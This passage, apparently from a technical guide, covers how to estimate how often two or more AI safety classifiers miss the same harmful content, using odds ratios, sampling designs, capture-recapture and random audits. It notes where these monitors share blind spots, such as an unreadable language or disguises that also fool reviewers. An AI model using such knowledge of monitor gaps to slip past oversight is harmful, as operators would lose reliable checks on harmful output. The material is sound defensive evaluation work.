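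*A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) lists a program that plots both the conditional rate and the Coles coefficient across thresholds, with approximate standard errors. The plot is worth making, but neighbouring points share most of their cases, so a smooth line is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Back to the operating thresholds

The 12 joint misses at the relaxed thresholds lead to quite different joint miss rates at Table B's miss rates of 1.5%, depending on what the developer assumes will stay constant:

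| What stays constant | Conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 5.1 | 7% | 0.10% |
| 1.52 layers | 11% | 0.17% |
| Tetrachoric correlation of 0.46 | 13% | 0.20% |
| Conditional miss rate of 30% | 30% | 0.45% |

All four estimates are well above the 0.0225% expected under independence and below the zero-failure limit of 0.75%. But the highest is over four times the lowest, even before allowing for sampling error in the 12 joint misses.

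Four hundred cases are too few to show which assumption is right. With thresholds at which each classifier misses 5%, the four assumptions predict between 3.7 and 6 joint misses, a difference that chance could easily produce. The absence of joint misses in Table B doesn't show which is right either, because even if the second classifier had a 30% chance of missing each case the first one missed, it would catch all six about 12% of the time.

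*Dissecting the multivariate extremal index and tail dependence* (2017) warns that assuming tail dependence where there is none can overestimate the probability of joint extremes. In a safety test, overestimating that probability is better than underestimating it, so an operator who must choose one row should probably choose the last.

Even the last row can be too low if the classifiers share a small blind spot. Suppose neither classifier can read a language that accounts for 0.3% of harmful cases, and their misses on all other cases are independent. If each classifier misses 10% of harmful cases overall, the joint miss rate is 1.24%, compared with 1% under independence. In 400 cases, that is about 5 expected joint misses instead of 4, a difference too small to notice. If each misses 1.5% overall, the joint miss rate is 0.31%, or 14 times the rate under independence. A developer who extrapolated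 from the relaxed thresholds, assuming a constant odds ratio, would expect about 0.03%.

Tightening the thresholds removes the ordinary misses but leaves the blind spot the classifiers share. Relaxing them adds ordinary misses, which hide the blind spot. A larger test at the relaxed thresholds would not correct a wrong assumption, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with their fitted model.

### Sixty-seven models and the normal assumption

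Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use the normal model of shared errors to choose which language models to combine, and report that it describes real models' errors well. In their version, each language model's hidden score is the sum of a factor common to all of them, such as the difficulty of the question, and its own noise.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, fitted the same kind of model to 67 language models from 21 providers and reached a different conclusion. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The average tetrachoric correlation between two models' errors was 0.78, and a normal model using that correlation for every pair predicted a rate of 2.1%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the single-correlation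 prediction, with a 90% interval for the ratio from 1.7 to 3.4.

An earlier version of the analysis used phi, the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, as if it were the correlation between hidden scores. This produced a prediction of 0.16% and an apparent 32-fold discrepancy. Chen acknowledges the mistake, which is easy to make. Phi is nearly always closer to zero than the tetrachoric correlation for the same table.

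When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted failures was 1.0 for pairs and rose steadily to 2.5 for the full set. The ratio has to be 1 for pairs because the correlation is chosen to match each pair's joint errors, so the result does not show that the normal model underpredicts joint misses for two classifiers. An operator with five or ten classifiers has more reason to worry, because a normal model that fits every pair may still understate how often all of them miss together.

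Chen attributes the excess to a small group of problems that every model fails, like the unreadable language in the example above. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since every model would be marked wrong on those problems. The excess also appeared on 63 programming problems graded automatically by running tests, but there it depends on five problems that all 18 models failed.

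The question format also affected how often the models all failed together. On 79 graduate-level science questions, they were all wrong on 10 when they had to write the answer themselves, but on none when they could choose from a list. With a list, a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes guess correctly, and with dozens of models, one of them usually does. A safety classifier also chooses from a short list, but a lucky guess is much less likely to prevent a joint failure with two classifiers than with dozens.

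### A low correlation between scores

The scores of Anthropic's probe and text classifier are less correlated than those of two text classifiers, but this is weak evidence about joint misses. Cunningham and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all the exchanges by each classifier's score and correlates the two sets of ranks. The correlation depends on every exchange, and the misses are a tiny fraction of them.

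An extreme example shows how little the rank correlation may have to do with joint misses. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Suppose two classifiers each miss the 1.4% of cases to which they give the lowest scores, that these are the same cases for both, and that their scores are otherwise unrelated. Write p for the miss rate and rescale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The missed cases have an average rank of p/2 and the others an average of (1+p)/2, so the two averages are one half apart. The covariance of the ranks is therefore p(1−p)/4. Dividing by 1/12, the variance of evenly spread ranks, gives

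rank correlation = 3p(1 − p)

For p = 1.4% this is 0.04. The scores look practically unrelated, yet the second classifier adds no safety at all.

Two classifiers can also rank cases almost identically and have no joint misses. Suppose each misses the 1.4% of cases it ranks lowest, and those cases are the next-lowest 1.4% in the other's ranking. If the rankings are otherwise identical, their rank correlation is above 0.9999.

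Real classifiers will be less unusual than either pair, and a lower correlation across all attacks probably goes with fewer shared misses on average. But a developer who has the scores can also count the misses. Two classifiers that each miss 1.4% of 7,000 harmful cases would have 98 misses each and, if their failures were independent, about 1.4 joint misses. The four counts from a test of that size would reveal strong dependence.

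### Running the second classifier where it is informative

When the second classifier is expensive to run, the developer should run it on every case the first classifier missed, because only those can become joint misses. A random sample of the remaining cases is enough to estimate how the second classifier performs on them.

If the developer runs the second classifier on a random fraction f of the cases that the first caught, the expected counts in that row are fc and fd, and f cancels out of the odds ratio. Oversampling the first judge's misses left the odds ratio unchanged for Yang's pair for the same reason. Epidemiologists use this property in case–control studies, where they recruit everyone with a rare disease but only some of the healthy population.

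As an example, take 20,000 harmful cases and two independent classifiers that each miss 1.5%. Running the first classifier costs 0.1 cents per case and running the second costs 5 cents. The first misses about 300 cases. The developer can run the second on everything, or on those 300 and a random 1,700 of the rest, or can simply test both on 2,000 random cases:

| Second classifier runs on | Cost | Expected joint misses | Chance of no joint miss | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
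|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 cases | $1,020 | 4.5 | 1% | estimate divided and multiplied by 2.6 |
| 300 misses and 1,700 others | $120 | 4.5 | 1% | estimate divided and multiplied by 2.7 |
| 2,000 random cases | $102 | 0.45 | 64% | usually starts at 0 |

(The first two intervals are rough, because the usual standard error is not very accurate with four or five joint misses.)

The second plan gives nearly the same precision as the first for about an eighth of the cost. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of joint misses, and both plans find all of them. The third plan costs almost as much as the second but would usually produce another table like Table B.

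A developer who needs only the joint miss rate can skip the 1,700 other cases. The second classifier's 300 runs on the first one's misses are enough to find every joint miss among the 20,000 cases. If there are none, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is 0.015%, and the computing costs $35.

These savings assume that the developer already has 20,000 cases known to be harmful. If finding and checking each one costs a dollar, the total cost falls only from $21,020 to $20,120. The plan suits developers who can generate cases cheaply or who have a large archive of them.

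### Which cases the developer may pick

The fraction f cancels because the sampling depends on only one classifier's verdict. Suppose a company saves storage by keeping every harmful case that at least one classifier missed, but only a tenth of those both caught. The counts are then a, b, c and d/10, and the odds ratio is a tenth of its true value. Two classifiers with a true odds ratio of 15 would appear to have one of 1.5, which is close to independence.

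Picking cases that look hard causes a different problem, because dependence varies with the mix of easy and hard cases. In the invented test set of 360 easy and 40 hard cases, the pooled odds ratio was 13.6. A developer who runs both classifiers on all 40 hard cases and 36 random easy ones would get an odds ratio of 3.2 on average. That figure is correct for a population where more than half the cases are hard, but not for the original mix.

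If the developer recorded how likely each case was to be picked, weighting can undo the change. Each easy case had a 1 in 10 chance, so it counts as ten cases, and the weighted counts give 13.6 again on average. The drawback is that a single joint miss among the easy cases would also count as ten. When an expert has picked cases by hand because they seemed tricky, nobody knows those chances, so no weighting can recover the original quantity. Such a collection is still useful for finding joint misses to fix.

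### When nobody has checked the passed cases

In live traffic, nobody knows in advance which messages are harmful. Reviewers usually check the messages that at least one classifier flagged, and from these they can count the harmful ones that only the first classifier missed (b), that only the second missed (c) and that both caught (d). They rarely check messages that both classifiers passed, so the number of joint misses is usually unknown, although a monitoring dashboard may well display it as zero. This zero is much less informative than the zeros in Tables A and B, where all 400 cases were known to be harmful and were checked for joint misses.

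A common way to fill the gap comes from biologists who count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Applied to two classifiers, this method, called capture–recapture, estimates how many harmful messages neither one caught. Independence means that the second classifier has the same odds of a miss whether the first missed or caught the message:

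a/b = c/d, so a = bc/d

Suppose that in one month b = 120, c = 90 and d = 2,700. The estimate is 120 × 90/2,700 = 4 joint misses.

This estimate can't be evidence that the classifiers fail independently, because it assumes that they do. Putting a = 4 into the table gives an odds ratio of exactly 1, and estimating a this way would give the same result for any values of b, c and d. The assumption is also most likely to fail in the dangerous direction, making the estimate too low, because messages that are hard for both classifiers are the ones missing from the data.

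Rearranging the definition of the odds ratio gives a version that doesn't assume independence:

a = odds ratio × bc/d

The operator can't estimate the odds ratio from these data but can try values measured elsewhere:

| Assumed odds ratio | Joint misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (Yang's rule layer and Opus) | 3 | 0.12% |
| 1 (independence) | 4 | 0.14% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 15.2 (Yang's Haiku and Opus) | 61 | 2% |
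| 48.5 (Yang's Opus and Sonnet) | 194 | 6% |

The three known counts are the same in every row. An operator who pairs two language-model judges and reports 4 joint misses could be wrong by a factor of 15 or more.

Adding a third classifier gives seven known counts instead of three, which is enough to estimate how the two classifiers in each pair depend on each other among the messages that at least one classifier caught. Estimating how many messages all three missed still requires an assumption, usually that the odds ratio between two of the classifiers is the same whether the third catches or misses the message.

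In a cascade such as Anthropic's, the second classifier doesn't run on traffic that the probe passes, so b is unknown as well as a, and the operator can't use the formula. Running the second classifier on a random sample of the passed traffic would give an estimate of b, but not of a.

### Auditing the passed cases

A random audit estimates the number of joint misses from data instead of relying on the assumption. Reviewers read a random sample of the messages that both classifiers passed and count the harmful ones. If they read 5% of these messages and find 3 harmful ones, the estimate is 3/0.05 = 60 joint misses. The sample has to be random, because reports from users or journalists would favour the kinds of harm that people notice.

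The necessary size depends on how many joint misses the operator wants to rule out. The calculation is the one behind the zero-failure bound. To rule out K joint misses with 95% confidence, reviewers must find no harmful message in a random share

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

of the passed messages, or about 3/K when K is large. With the counts above and a million passed messages in the month, the audit would need to be this large:

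| Joint misses to rule out | Corresponding odds ratio | Share to audit | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 | 31% | 312,000 |
| 20 or more | 5 | 14% | 139,000 |
| 60 or more | 15 | 4.9% | 48,700 |
| 200 or more | 50 | 1.5% | 14,900 |

If reviewers spent a minute on each message and found nothing, they would need about 810 hours to rule out an odds ratio of 15. Most operators could not demonstrate near-independence this way.

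Reviewers can detect strong dependence by reading fewer messages than they would need to rule it out. If they read 50,000 messages and find 3 harmful ones, the 95% interval for the total is about 12 to 175 joint misses. This puts the odds ratio between 3 and 44, so the classifiers almost certainly tend to miss the same messages. If the classifiers were independent, with 4 joint misses in the month, the audit would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one.

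Scores can make the audit more efficient. Suppose that 48 of 60 joint misses are in the highest-scoring tenth of passed messages, those that came closest to being flagged. Reading 25,000 messages from that tenth and 25,000 from the rest would find about 12 joint misses, instead of the 3 expected from a random sample of the same size, and reduce the standard error of the estimated total from about 34 to 24. The operator must still sample the low-scoring messages, because a harmful message that both classifiers pass with low scores is the best sign of a shared blind spot. Each joint miss found there would count as 36 in the estimated total.

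Reviewers' mistakes matter more in an audit than in an ordinary test because nearly every message they read is harmless. If they wrongly label one harmless message in a thousand as harmful, an audit of 50,000 messages will produce about 50 false joint misses alongside the 3 real ones. A second reading of every message labelled harmful removes most of these with little extra work. It is harder to correct the reverse error, where a reviewer labels a harmful message as harmless. The disguise that deceived the classifiers may also deceive the reviewer, and a language model used as the reviewer may share misses with both classifiers. The operator can estimate how many harmful messages reviewers miss by mixing known ones into the audit, but only for kinds of harm that somebody has already recognised.
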